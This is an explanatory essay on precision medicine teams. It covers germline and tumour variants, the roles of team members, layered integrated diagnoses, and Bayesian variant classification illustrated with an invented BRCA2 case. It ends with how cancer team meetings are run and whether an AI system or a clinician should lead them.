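# Who should lead precision medicine teams, an AI system or a clinician, and who is accountable for the integrated diagnosis

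## The people, the evidence and the AI systems in a precision medicine team

In precision medicine, clinicians use information about a patient's genes, environment and way of life to decide how to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. This definition closely follows *Precision Medicine*, an entry by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), where "personalized medicine" means more or less the same thing. Much of the new information is genetic, and its use is spreading beyond specialist clinics. Under the NHS ten-year plan, genomics is to play a part in half of all hospital interactions by 2035, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity.

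Precision medicine uses gene tests, tissue samples, scans, family history and clinical records, and no single profession can interpret all of them. A multidisciplinary team (MDT), a group of professionals from several disciplines who review a case together, has to combine this evidence into one diagnosis and one plan. AI systems now do some of that work, which raises the questions of whether an AI system or a clinician should lead the team and who is accountable for the diagnosis.

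### A cancer and a rare disease

Olaparib is a tablet for certain cancers. NICE, whose recommendations determine which drugs the NHS in England funds, explains that the drug blocks PARP, an enzyme that cells use to repair damaged DNA, and so stops cancer cells from growing and spreading while affecting healthy cells much less (European Pharmaceutical Review, *NICE guidance recommends olaparib for breast and prostate cancers*). NICE recommends olaparib for adults whose prostate cancer has spread, has stopped responding to hormone treatment (including one of the newer hormonal drugs) and has a mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2, two genes that also help repair DNA. A man with the same scans and symptoms but no such mutation does not qualify.

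The rare-disease example is a baby with carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency, in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. Doctors can restrict protein, give drugs that remove nitrogen, use dialysis in a crisis and eventually transplant a liver. Even so, *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* reports mortality of about 50% in early infancy when the disease begins at birth. *CRISPRing through time* describes how rapid genome sequencing found that the baby had inherited a different disabling variant in the CPS1 gene from each parent. A parent with one such variant still has a working copy of the gene and usually stays well, but the baby had no working copy.

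The doctors then gave the baby a gene editor made for this one patient to correct the variant inherited from the father. *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* puts the time from diagnosis to first infusion at about seven months. After two infusions, the child tolerated more protein, needed half the previous dose of nitrogen-scavenging medicine and came through viral illnesses without an ammonia crisis. This is one patient, and the long-term effects remain unknown. But the case shows that treatment sometimes depends on a very exact diagnosis. Knowing that the baby had CPS1 deficiency would have been enough for the standard treatment, but the doctors needed to know the exact variant to use a gene editor.

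### Inherited variants and tumour variants

An inherited (germline) variant is present in every cell of the body, and each child of a carrier usually has a one-in-two chance of receiving it. A tumour (somatic) variant arises during life in the cells that become the cancer, and nobody inherits it. NICE describes the authorised use of olaparib as covering BRCA mutations that are "germline and/or somatic", so the origin of the mutation does not affect the choice of drug. It does matter a great deal to the man's daughter, because she may have inherited the mutation if it is germline.

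A tumour test can reveal inherited variants because tumour cells descend from ordinary cells and keep the variants those cells carried. Ceyhan-Birsoy, Misyura and Mandelker (2020) point out in *A Clinical Approach to Detecting Germline Pathogenic Variants From Tumor-Only Sequencing* that sequencing the tumour alone picks up these variants, but that it can be hard to tell which ones are inherited without a normal sample for comparison. *Clinical integration of germline findings from a tumor testing precision medicine program* describes the cleaner method of sequencing tumour and normal samples from the same patient and subtracting the variants in the normal sample from those in the tumour. Many laboratories sequence only the tumour because it costs less.

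They then have to work from clues. One is the variant allele fraction, the share of DNA readings at a given position that show the variant. An inherited variant is normally on one of the two copies of a gene in every cell, so its fraction tends to be near a half, though gains and losses of DNA in the tumour can shift it. Another clue is the gene itself. In *Germline-focused analysis of tumour-detected variants in 49,264 cancer patients*, Kuzbari, Bandlamudi and colleagues found that, after filtering, more than 80% of the variants that tumour tests detected in BRCA1, BRCA2 and PALB2 were inherited. For TP53, APC and STK11 the figure was below 2%, although inherited variants in those genes also cause cancer.

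The difference matters because following up every finding would do harm as well as good. A person with an inherited TP53 variant has a high lifetime risk of several cancers, and UK guidelines recommend surveillance from birth, with whole-body and brain MRI every year. For solid cancers, UK clinicians usually follow up a TP53 finding only if the patient is under 30 or has a relevant personal or family history, according to *Somatic and germline genetic testing pathways in haematological malignancies* (Speight, Hamblin and colleagues, 2026). Blood cancers are harder to assess because the blood sample that would normally serve as the healthy comparison contains the cancer, so the team may need a skin sample instead.

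Speight and colleagues also describe how professions disagree about following up an inherited variant in a gene called DDX41, found in more than 3% of adults with certain blood cancers. Confirming the variant often doesn't change the patient's immediate treatment, and it adds to the workload of an already busy service. But it matters if a sibling is a possible transplant donor, and some laboratories hesitate to test relatives until someone has confirmed the patient's own result.

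A tumour test that finds no variants does not rule out an inherited one, because most tumour panels leave out some relevant genes and can miss large rearrangements of DNA. The results in *Genetic Counseling and Germline Testing in the Era of Tumor Sequencing* are encouraging, since all 24 confirmed inherited variants had also appeared in the tumour results, but tumour panels cannot replace a dedicated test for inherited variants.

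### The members of the team

The treating clinician, an oncologist for the man with prostate cancer or a paediatrician for the baby, knows the patient. The oncologist, for example, knows how the man coped with his last drug, whether he could tolerate another, and what he wants, none of which is in a laboratory's records. The treating clinician writes the referral at the start and the treatment plan at the end and, as a doctor, needs a medical licence.

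Clinical geneticists are doctors who specialise in connecting a patient's visible features, at any age and in any organ, to a plausible genetic cause. According to the NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Roles in clinical genetics*, they are responsible for diagnosis and long-term care, including the care of patients who do not yet have a diagnosis. *Harmonizing the genetic counselor profession in Europe* (Pestoff, Cordier and colleagues, 2026) notes that their specialty has had common regulation across the European Union since 2011.

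Genetic counsellors bring knowledge of the patient's family to the team. *Career Structure for Genetic Counsellors and Support Roles* (2026), published by the AGNC, the British professional association, says that they order genetic tests, calculate risks, interpret variants and find relatives who may be in danger. They also represent the patient in team meetings and explain the outcome afterwards. A consultation takes 45 minutes on average. The genetic counsellor Pooja Dasani says that any health professional may do some genetic counselling, but genetic counsellors have specific training. The UK had about 300 genetic counsellors in 2022.

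Genetic counsellors have a less settled legal standing than any other clinical member of the team. In the UK, those who train through the NHS Scientist Training Programme register as clinical scientists with the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), the statutory regulator. Others join a register kept by the Academy for Healthcare Science, and the Professional Standards Authority accredits that register, according to Prospects. HCPC's *Professions and protected titles* does not list "genetic counsellor".

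Elsewhere, the rules vary by country. According to Pestoff and colleagues, Austria, Belgium and Germany treat genetic counselling as a medical act that only doctors may perform, and only France and Iceland legally recognise it as a separate profession. *The global status of genetic counselors in 2023* (Ormond, Abad and colleagues, 2024) recorded no national regulation in France or Iceland, but did record it in the Netherlands, where counsellors come under the rules for specialist nurses and physician assistants. The findings may conflict partly because the two teams counted different things, since a law can name a profession without setting up a register for it. Ormond and colleagues also relied on a single respondent for most countries.

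The legal status of genetic counsellors varies within the US and Canada. Forty US states license them, according to NSGC Perspectives' *Recognition and Reimbursement*. The Washington State Department of Health requires even licensed counsellors to have a signed agreement with a physician before ordering laboratory tests, which British counsellors don't need. Canada has over 600 genetic counsellors but, as the certification board CBGC acknowledges, no consistent legal recognition for them.

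Pathologists and radiologists are doctors who may never meet the patient. The pathologist examines the tissue, names the type of cancer and estimates how much of a sample is tumour, which scientists need to know to interpret the variant allele fraction. The radiologist can tell from scans where the disease is and whether it is growing. Both write reports. They work with other regulated professionals, including biomedical scientists and diagnostic radiographers, whose titles are protected in the UK.

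Laboratory scientists know what a genetic test can and cannot detect. In British laboratories, genetic technologists process samples and run the machines, while clinical scientists help to choose the test, interpret the result and write the report for the clinician. According to the Academy for Healthcare Science's *HCPC share statement on Clinical Scientist Titles* (2026), an unregistered person who uses the title "clinical scientist" with intent to deceive commits a crime.

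Bioinformaticians build and run the software that reduces a sequencing machine's output to a list short enough for people to examine. They know how the filtering works and so what it might have removed. *Genomic scientists*, another guide from the NHS Genomics Education Programme, also gives them the duty of withholding from the rest of the team any findings a patient has asked not to learn. Most NHS bioinformaticians register as clinical scientists, but the HCPC protects no title specific to bioinformaticians or medical data scientists.

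### From referral to plan

Suppose the oncologist refers the man with prostate cancer for a tumour test. A trained staff member explains the test and obtains his consent. The pathologist confirms that the biopsy contains enough cancer, technologists sequence its DNA, the bioinformatician's software filters the data, and a clinical scientist decides which variants belong in the report. Meanwhile, the radiologist reports on his latest scans. By then, several people have each reached a conclusion about part of his case.

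A tumour board, an MDT meeting about cancer patients, brings the parts together. According to *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment*, its core members are usually a surgeon, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist, supported by geneticists. As tumour sequencing grew, hospitals set up molecular tumour boards to deal with the genetic findings. *Optimizing Precision Oncology* links this development to the need for specialised expertise. Human geneticists and bioinformaticians are regular members of these boards.

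Hospitals run the meetings differently. *Use and utility of endocrine multidisciplinary tumour board* describes meetings at Careggi University Hospital in Italy, where an experienced endocrinologist coordinates, the patient's own doctor presents the case, and everyone looks at the scans together on two large screens. *Molecular Tumor Board-Guided Targeted Treatments for Biliary Tract Cancers* describes a Canadian board for bile duct cancers whose members ask what each variant does, whether it drives the cancer, and whether a drug or trial exists for it. They prefer a drug approved for that use, then a clinical trial, then a drug approved only for other uses.

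At the University Hospital Zurich, the board only makes a recommendation, and the treating physician and the patient make the final decision, according to *Precision Oncology Guided by Genomic Profiling in Breast Cancer*. The process would be different for the baby with CPS1 deficiency. The team would need samples from both parents, a clinical geneticist would have the central role, and there would be no list of existing drugs to match against the result.

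The man's BRCA finding should also lead to counselling, a test for inherited variants and perhaps tests for his relatives. This follow-up is easily missed. *Application of a concise video to improve patient understanding* reports a chart review of 176 patients who had had tumour tests, 18 of whom had results that called for a test for inherited variants. Eight had already had one. Of the other ten, only three got a referral or a test within six months. The numbers are small and some referrals may have come later, but the seven who got neither had possible inherited variants in genes such as BRCA2 and PTEN, for which screening programmes exist.

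### Classifiers, language models, agents and orchestrators

A team can use AI systems at almost any point in this path, and some systems cover more of it than others. A single-task classifier takes one kind of input and returns one of a fixed set of answers. Given a digital image of the man's biopsy, it might return "cancer" or "no cancer" with a probability. It cannot use his family history, because it accepts only images. An advantage of this narrowness is that anyone with enough biopsies of known diagnosis can count its mistakes.

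A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text, and often on images, that produces written answers. It can draft a recommendation from a pathology report, a list of variants and a treatment history, but it can use only the information it gets from its training and its users. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* tested an LLM that is old by 2026 standards on 20 consecutive cases from the molecular tumour board in Augsburg, Germany. The study left out the patients' ages and other illnesses, which an oncologist at the bedside would know, on the grounds that the choice of therapy depended mainly on tumour biology and earlier treatment.

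An agent is an AI system, now usually built on an LLM, that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It could search the man's records without someone having to paste in his history, look up his BRCA variant in a database, and identify a missing scan report and request it. An orchestrator is software that divides a case among several agents and combines their output. One agent might handle the pathology, another the scans and a third the genetics, while the orchestrator sets the order of work and assembles the draft diagnosis. On paper, the orchestrator's role looks much like that of whoever runs the tumour board.

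Support workers, not only senior staff, may check AI output. In the AGNC's career structure, a genomic associate is a support worker who is supervised by a registered professional but is not registered themselves. One of their tasks is to check an AI-generated family history diagram for accuracy and completeness.

### Two questions

Roles in these teams were unclear even before they used AI. In 2023 CADTH, then Canada's agency for assessing drugs and health technologies, reported that some health professionals had trouble determining who orders a genetic test, who interprets the result and who guides the patient through treatment. Some of those tasks could now be given to an AI system, too.

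Who should lead the team depends largely on who can do the work of leading well, and an AI system could in principle do parts of that work better than any clinician. Accountability for the integrated diagnosis, the single conclusion that reconciles all the evidence, depends on more than skill. Whoever is accountable must explain and justify the conclusion to others and bear the consequences if it was wrongly made. A regulator can strike a clinical scientist off a register and a patient can sue a doctor or a hospital, but neither can do the same to software, however accurate it is. The two roles are already separate in Zurich, where a board of specialists works out the recommendation and the treating physician, who may have contributed little to the genetic reasoning, decides with the patient whether to act on it.

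## What an integrated diagnosis is and who signs it

Before a tumour board can recommend a treatment, someone has to establish what the patient has. An integrated diagnosis is a single diagnostic conclusion that reconciles several kinds of evidence, such as reports from a pathologist, a radiologist and a genetics laboratory. Even careful reports can conflict, for instance because the pathologist named the tumour from its appearance before the sequencing result came back. Someone has to compare the reports, work out the reasons for any conflict and write down one conclusion.

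The diagnosis is a claim about the disease, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what the patient wants. A treatment recommendation also depends on the patient's other illnesses, which drugs the health service pays for and what she is willing to go through. Two patients with the same diagnosis can therefore reasonably have different treatments.

The similar term "integrated diagnostics" is vaguer. *Incorporating Integrated Diagnostics into Precision Oncology Care* (Balogh, Graig and colleagues, 2024) summarises a US National Academies workshop where the pathologist Kojo Elenitoba-Johnson said that the term had no consensus definition. He cited a working definition from the radiologist Hedvig Hricak, in which imaging, pathology and laboratory testing converge with the help of information technology. Hricak stressed that this meant much more than a dashboard that collects data. A screen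 that shows a scan beside a list of variants still leaves the viewer to reconcile them.

### The layered report for brain tumours

Pathologists long named brain tumours mainly by how they looked under a microscope. The fifth edition of the World Health Organization's (WHO) international classification, published in 2021, makes genetic changes part of the definition of many of these tumours. For example, a tumour in an adult must now have a mutation in one of the IDH genes and have lost particular parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 to be classed as an oligodendroglioma. Other tumour types are still defined by appearance alone.

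The classification recommends a layered report with the integrated diagnosis at the top. The layers below it are the histological diagnosis (what the tissue looks like), the grade (1 to 4), and a list of the molecular findings.

In one example report for the 2021 edition, a tumour looks like an oligodendroglioma, but sequencing shows a duplication in the FGFR1 gene. The integrated diagnosis is "diffuse low-grade glioma, MAPK pathway-altered", named after the signalling pathway the duplication affects, and "oligodendroglioma" appears only in the layer below. An oncologist given separate tissue and sequencing reports might well have combined them as "oligodendroglioma with an FGFR1 duplication", which is not a diagnosis in the classification. The layered report gives the oncologist the correct diagnosis and also records that the tissue alone suggested a different one.

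In another model report, the tumour is an ependymoma, but the sample was too poor for sequencing and too little tissue remained for another kind of genetic test. The pathologist therefore adds "NOS", for "not otherwise specified", to the integrated diagnosis on the top line, so that readers can see it is incomplete, and gives the reason in the molecular layer.

*Pediatric CNS tumors and 2021 WHO classification* treats the layered report as part of what oncologists need from a pathology report, which a pathologist normally signs. So the pathologist takes responsibility for the molecular findings as well as the tissue findings, even if a different laboratory did the sequencing.

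### The single report for blood cancers in England

England has gone further and organised diagnostic services around the integrated report. NICE's guideline *Haematological cancers* (NG47, 2016) recommends that specialist diagnostic services handle samples from everyone with a suspected blood cancer. NICE's *Quality statement 1* defines the report they produce as a single IT-generated summary of all the laboratory results for one episode of a patient's illness, including the appearance of the cells and tissue, the proteins on the cells, the chromosomes and the genes.

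The samples arrive at one reception point and follow a pathway that the service has set for that type of sample or clinical problem. The tests overlap on purpose, so that one can expose an error in another. A second person checks the report (NICE calls this double reporting), and specialists in blood diseases and their pathology authorise it. If an outside laboratory does one of the tests, the specialist service remains responsible for the sample and adds the result to its report. In an emergency, the service can release individual results early.

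NICE divides the responsibility among several people. Specialists authorise the individual reports, and a formally appointed director is responsible for the quality of reporting across the service. The haematopathologist, a specialist in blood cancer pathology, decides the order in which the results appear and can explain them to the multidisciplinary team (MDT). The MDT recommends a treatment, and an individual clinician discusses it with the patient. Software already assembles the integrated report in this arrangement but does not authorise it.

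Sending the separate results to the treating doctor, who knows the patient, would probably make diagnosis worse, according to *Haematological cancers* (Snowden, O'Connell and colleagues, 2017), a summary by the guideline committee. Most British haematologists have trained in the laboratory as well as the clinic, but the committee argues that the methods are too complex, the classification keeps changing, and false results are best caught in the laboratory that produced them. It cites older evidence, mostly on lymphoma, that doctors misdiagnosed between 5% and 15% of blood cancers.

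The evidence that integrated services do better is weaker than one would expect for a national policy. The committee found 19 studies and rated them low quality. None directly compared an integrated service with another kind. Many compared a first diagnosis with an expert's review of the same case, which supports using experts at least as much as it supports integration. In the committee's economic model, specialist services cost less per diagnosis and gave patients more years of healthy life, but the health benefits came from the committee's own assumptions about the effects of misdiagnosis.

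Practice has lagged behind the guideline too. *Implementation of the updated NICE haematological cancers (NG47) improving outcomes guidelines* (Cartwright, Snowden and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the 17 services in England and received replies from ten. Seven issued final integrated reports, and only six issued reports with all the information needed to manage the disease. All three services that worked as a single laboratory issued such complete reports, compared with three of the seven that linked separate laboratories. Nine of the ten had suitable specialists to authorise reports, so at least three services had the right people to sign but did not issue complete reports. The MDT was not a dependable check either, because it reviewed every new diagnosis in only two services. The seven services that didn't reply may well be doing worse.

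Both kinds of report are also narrower than the integrated diagnosis a precision medicine team needs, because they combine laboratory evidence but do not routinely include scans or family history. This matters less when diagnosing a brain tumour with a typical mutation than when assessing a woman who may have inherited her risk of cancer.

### How a laboratory classifies a variant

When a tumour test finds a BRCA2 variant, the team has to find out whether the patient inherited it and, separately, whether it is harmful, since many inherited variants are not. Most laboratories judge harm using rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published in 2015. As *The future role of facial image analysis in ACMG classification guidelines* explains, the rules contain 28 criteria of different strengths and sort variants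 into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign.

*Strong functional data for pathogenicity or neutrality classify BRCA2 DNA-binding-domain variants* lists evidence from population data, computer predictions, laboratory experiments and segregation (whether the relatives who have the disease also have the variant). Under the 2015 rules, each class requires certain combinations of evidence. For instance, one very strong and one strong piece of evidence are enough to classify a variant as pathogenic.

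Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, turned these verbal rules into arithmetic. In Bayesian reasoning, one starts with a probability (the prior) and revises it as evidence comes in, which gives the posterior. The calculation is easiest in odds:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

posterior odds = prior odds × odds for each piece of evidence

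posterior probability = posterior odds ÷ (1 + posterior odds)

The odds for a piece of evidence are how many times more likely that evidence is if the variant is harmful than if it is harmless. According to *A machine learning approach based on ACMG/AMP guidelines for genomic variant classification*, Tavtigian and colleagues suggested a prior probability of 0.1 that a variant is harmful and odds of 350 for very strong evidence. Each step down in strength takes the square root of the odds, so strong evidence has odds of 18.7, moderate evidence 4.33 and supporting evidence 2.08. Evidence that a variant is harmless has the reciprocal odds, such as 1/18.7 for strong evidence.

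A variant is classified as pathogenic if its posterior probability of being pathogenic is above 0.99, a threshold that *Re-evaluation of missense variant classifications in NF2* presents alongside the original rules. A variant with a probability from 0.90 to 0.99 is likely pathogenic. One between 0.10 and 0.90 is a variant of uncertain significance, which means the evidence does not show whether it causes disease. The two benign classes are below 0.10.

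Tavtigian and colleagues found that only 2 of the 18 combinations in the 2015 rules were inconsistent with the arithmetic. It also handles conflicting evidence, classifying a variant as likely pathogenic, likely benign or uncertain depending on how strong the evidence is on each side. In *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker later converted the odds into points that laboratory staff can add up.

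The 2015 rules remain the usual basis for classification. *Bayesian Integration of Tumor Mutational Signatures and Somatic Features Refines Pathogenicity Assessment* describes current practice as relying largely on these rules, which it says give limited guidance on conflicting evidence. Specialists have added criteria for individual genes because laboratories using the same rules sometimes reached different classifications. *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing in hereditary breast and ovarian cancer* mentions an expert group for BRCA1 and BRCA2, and in practice a laboratory would follow that group's more detailed criteria.

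### An invented case

This case is invented and much simplified. A 46-year-old woman has breast cancer. A tumour test finds a BRCA2 variant, and a blood test confirms she inherited it. Her oncologist is considering olaparib. Suppose she can have the drug only if the variant is pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

The laboratory has three pieces of evidence. In a published experiment, cells with the variant repaired their DNA badly, which counts as strong evidence. The variant is missing from large databases of the general population (moderate), and a computer program predicts that it damages the protein (supporting). The prior of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 1 to 9, so the calculation is:

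posterior odds = 1/9 × 18.7 × 4.33 × 2.08 = 18.7

posterior probability = 18.7 ÷ 19.7 = 0.95

The variant is likely pathogenic, and the oncologist can offer olaparib.

Meanwhile, the genetic counsellor has drawn up the family tree. The woman's mother and maternal aunt both had breast cancer before they were 50, but tests show that neither has the variant. The woman inherited it from her father's side, where two of his sisters, now in their seventies, have it and have never had cancer. The variant does not track with the disease in this family. Suppose this counts as strong evidence against harm, with odds of 1/18.7. The posterior odds, which were 18.7, fall to 1, and the probability falls to 0.50.

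| Evidence added | Odds | Probability afterwards | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | – | 0.10 | – |
| Experiment on DNA repair | 18.7 | 0.68 | Uncertain |
| Missing from population databases | 4.33 | 0.90 | Likely pathogenic (borderline) |
| Computer prediction | 2.08 | 0.95 | Likely pathogenic |
| Does not track with disease in the family | 1/18.7 | 0.50 | Uncertain |

The oncologist can no longer offer olaparib on the basis of this variant. If the woman has already started taking it, she and the oncologist need to discuss stopping. Testing her relatives for a variant that may be harmless cannot establish whether they are at risk, and the cancers on her mother's side remain unexplained.

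These numbers are less exact than they look. The prior is a convention, and with a prior of 0.05 the laboratory's three pieces of evidence would have given just under 0.90, leaving the variant uncertain from the start. A real laboratory might also give this family's history less weight, because breast cancer is common enough that two relatives could have it for unrelated reasons, and some people with a harmful BRCA2 variant never develop cancer. The 0.95 figure is the probability that the variant is disease-causing, not that it caused this woman's cancer or that olaparib will work.

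A probability of 0.50 also doesn't mean the variant is harmless. A patient with few other options might think an even chance is good enough to try the drug, while a health service might refuse to pay for it, even if both agree on the diagnosis.

Nobody in this case has signed for the whole conclusion. A clinical scientist signs the variant report, a pathologist signs the tumour report, and the counsellor writes a letter about the family. The oncologist receives all three and has to act on them. Real teams have the same difficulty. *From Variant Interpretation to Biomarker Translation* (Zhang, Lang and Liu, 2026), a review of inherited nerve and muscle diseases, warns that it may be unclear who is responsible for interpreting combined molecular results, communicating them and acting on them, especially when the results are suggestive rather than definitive.

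### Three errors and who could notice them

Suppose an input was wrong because the clinical scientist took the experimental result from a paper about a neighbouring variant. This mistake is easy to make because scientists do not always number the positions in a protein the same way. In some brain tumours, for example, the change that pathologists know as K27M appears in sequencing reports at position 28, because only the sequencing convention counts the first building block of the protein. Without the experimental result, the laboratory's evidence for the woman's variant gives 0.50 instead of 0.95, before anyone looks at her family.

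A second scientist could catch this mistake by opening the original paper, but not by rereading the draft report, which is internally consistent. The oncologist has almost no chance of noticing, because "likely pathogenic" looks the same whether or not the experiment was on the right variant.

A missing input is harder for the laboratory to catch. Suppose the experiment was on the right variant, but the counsellor's findings are only in her letter to the family and never reach the laboratory. Everything in the variant report is true, and the calculation is correct for the evidence included, but the result is 0.95 when it should be 0.50. Double reporting does not help if both scientists have the same incomplete file. The counsellor is most likely to notice, if she sees the variant report and knows that her finding would change it. A scientist who saw that the file had no family evidence could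 also ask her for it.

Laboratories lose track of evidence from elsewhere. Three of the ten blood-cancer services surveyed by Cartwright and colleagues did not add results from outside laboratories to their final reports. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet because nobody has ordered the test. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which adding further DNA, RNA or protein tests to standard gene sequencing raised the share of patients with a diagnosis from 34% to 62%. A label like the "NOS" on brain tumour reports would help in both cases. If the woman's report had said "likely pathogenic, family not yet tested", the oncologist would have known to wait or ask.

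A laboratory can also have all the right evidence and combine it wrongly. Suppose it has the counsellor's finding and has correctly arrived at a probability of 0.50. The scientist then runs three more prediction programs, which all predict damage, and counts each result as new supporting evidence. Multiplying the odds by 2.08 three times raises them from 1 to 9, which brings the probability back up to 0.90. The variant is again on the border of likely pathogenic, and the woman may get the drug.

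The scientist has recorded all four predictions accurately, but it is a mistake to treat them as independent. If the programs learned from much the same data, they will tend to be wrong about the same variants, and the fourth prediction adds very little to the first. Multiplying odds is valid only when each piece of evidence adds information the others do not contain. *OtoVCE*, which describes a system that uses a language model to help classify variants in hearing-loss genes, openly assumes independence. It also notes that the ACMG/AMP rules cap the total weight of computer predictions, which limits the error when the assumption is false.

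A bioinformatician who knew how the programs were built, or a scientist who remembered the cap, could have spotted the double counting. The counsellor and the oncologist would probably have found the report more convincing because four programs agreed.

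## What leading a team consists of

In the invented BRCA2 case, the laboratory overestimated the risk because the counsellor's findings were only in her letter to the family. Preventing that mistake takes very little knowledge of genetics, but someone has to know that the letter exists and that the laboratory needs it. Judging whether the variant is harmful and explaining to the woman why she can't have olaparib are different jobs.

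Leading a multidisciplinary team involves at least nine jobs: choosing which cases to discuss, assembling the evidence, running the discussion, drawing out dissent, stating the conclusion, holding the authority to decide, telling the patient, following up, and being accountable for the result. Hospitals divide most of these jobs among a coordinator, a chair and the treating clinician, though one person could do all nine.

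### Who does these jobs now

The coordinator of a British cancer team is usually an administrator. Coordinators find the patients who are due for discussion, organise the meeting, make sure the files are there and record the outcome. Jalil, Lamb and colleagues (2012) surveyed 265 coordinators in *The cancer multi-disciplinary team from the co-ordinators’ perspective*. About three-quarters could send out a local meeting's decisions the same day, but more than a third said a coordinator's opinion never carries weight in a treatment decision.

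The chair runs the discussion. *Role of the Chair*, from the Australian government's cancer agency, Cancer Australia, lists the duties as keeping to the agenda, opening each discussion, prompting everyone to contribute, helping to resolve conflicts, and summing up and inviting further comments before the next case. It also warns that strong leadership does not mean dominating the clinical decision. The role can rotate or be shared. NHS Wales' *MDT Charter* (2024) separates the roles of chair and team lead, so the person who chairs the meeting need not lead the team the rest of the week.

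None of these duties requires the most senior doctor. Two-thirds of the coordinators who answered Jalil and colleagues' question about chairing said a surgeon chaired their meetings, though two said a coordinator did. 84% thought meetings went just as well when the usual chair was away. Those are impressions, but they suggest most teams have more than one capable chair. *Implementing a Multidisciplinary Tumor Board in the Community Practice Setting* notes that the chair is often an established physician leader but can come from any specialty. *Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, a review of research on cancer teams, mentions a proposal to have specialist nurses chair, so that nurses speak more and rank matters less.

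The treating clinician takes the team's conclusion to the patient. Like the Zurich board, an English cancer meeting can only recommend a treatment, and the patient must be present when the decision is made, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Proposals for the reshaping of cancer services in England* (2025). Treating clinicians and patients sometimes depart from the recommendation. *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* (Soukup, Murtagh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which between 1% and 16% of recommendations were not carried out.

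In England's blood cancer services, the diagnosis rests with the specialists who authorise the integrated report. A team can therefore have one person make the final decision on the diagnosis and another on the treatment.

### Coordination, decision authority and accountability

Leading a team involves three functions that a hospital can assign to different people. Coordination means arranging who supplies what evidence and when, and the order in which the team discusses it. Decision authority is the recognised power to decide which diagnosis or plan the team adopts. Accountability means having to answer for that decision afterwards.

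A meeting coordinator has a great deal of coordination to do and almost no decision authority. The woman with the BRCA2 variant has the authority to turn down olaparib, and she owes nobody a justification if she does. The director of an English blood cancer service is accountable for the quality of reports that other specialists authorised. (How far the other members of a team are liable for its recommendation is a question for the law.)

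Influence is a separate part of leading a team. A surgeon who talks for half the meeting may well determine what the team recommends, even if the hospital's rules give every member an equal say. Studies of real meetings are useful for examining influence because they record who takes part.

### How well human-led meetings work

Clinicians at cancer meetings have little time to discuss each patient. Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017) summarises the charity's study of 624 patient discussions at 24 meetings. The average discussion lasted three minutes, and more than half took two minutes or less. About three experts contributed to each. When information or the right expert was missing, the team sometimes had to postpone its decision to the next meeting.

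In *Multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer care need to change*, Purushotham (2017), the charity's senior clinical adviser, gives the average as two minutes, which would fit if he means the median. He adds that only 14% of discussions included anything about the patient beyond the cancer, such as other illnesses or the patient's preferences. In the rest, the treating clinician had to weigh those things later without the team.

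Soukup and colleagues looked more closely at who took part by filming breast, colorectal and gynaecological cancer teams at three English teaching hospitals in 2015 and 2016. They discarded each team's first two meetings to let people get used to the camera. That left 822 case reviews, and they transcribed and analysed eight from each team, 24 in all.

The researchers compared each case review with a standard account of group decisions, in which a group defines the problem, discusses it, announces a decision and then carries it out. The cameras could capture only the first three stages. The teams went through all three in 21 of the 24 reviews. In one review they skipped the introduction of the case, and in two nobody announced the decision. An unannounced decision is a risk because the coordinator has to write down what the team agreed.

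Participation followed the rules much less closely. British guidelines expect surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses all to contribute to every case. All five groups contributed to only two of the 24 reviews (8%). Four contributed to nine, and only two or three contributed to the remaining 13 (54%). In 83% of the reviews, surgeons took part in every stage. In the gynaecological team, five of the eight discussions were between a surgeon and a pathologist.

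The sample is small, and the researchers chose it partly for clear sound and similar length. They also counted only speech, and a radiologist with nothing to add to a clear scan may be right to stay silent, so the 8% figure does not mean that the other 92% of conclusions were poor. Still, *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, which draws on the same recordings, found that surgeons spoke for 47% of the time and specialist nurses for 4%. Nurses often know the most about what the patient wants, so having nothing to say is unlikely to explain the gap.

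Some of those who stay silent disagree. He cites an Australian survey in which 85% of doctors had disagreed with treatment recommendations but 71% did not voice their dissent. Among British lung cancer nurses, only about half were willing to challenge other members of the team. A chair who only keeps the meeting to time will miss these objections.

Meetings do catch errors. In a study of 149 women with breast cancer referred by other hospitals, He reports, specialist radiologists changed 45% of the original scan reports, mostly because they found lesions the first reader had missed. Specialist pathologists changed the original tissue reading in 29% of cases, which altered the surgery for 9% of the patients. Specialists could reread scans and slides without a meeting, though, so this is better evidence for expert review than for group discussion.

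It is also unclear how much meetings lengthen patients' lives. Most studies in He's review found better survival among patients whom a team had discussed. In one study of inoperable lung cancer, mean survival was 280 days with a discussion and 205 without. But the sickest patients may die or start treatment before the next meeting, which would make survival look better in the discussed group even if the meeting had no effect. Randomised trials could resolve this, but they are hard to run where every patient already gets a discussion.

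Multidisciplinary team meetings seem to help most in difficult cases. In one study of colorectal cancer, the meeting changed the plan for 50% of complex cases and 3.4% of routine ones. For this reason, NHS England's *Streamlining Multi-Disciplinary Team Meetings* (2020) sets out a review of cases before the meeting, so that the full team can concentrate on the complex ones. Five years later, fewer than half of the staff in a national survey had heard of the guidance. Of those who had, 13% said their teams followed it fully.

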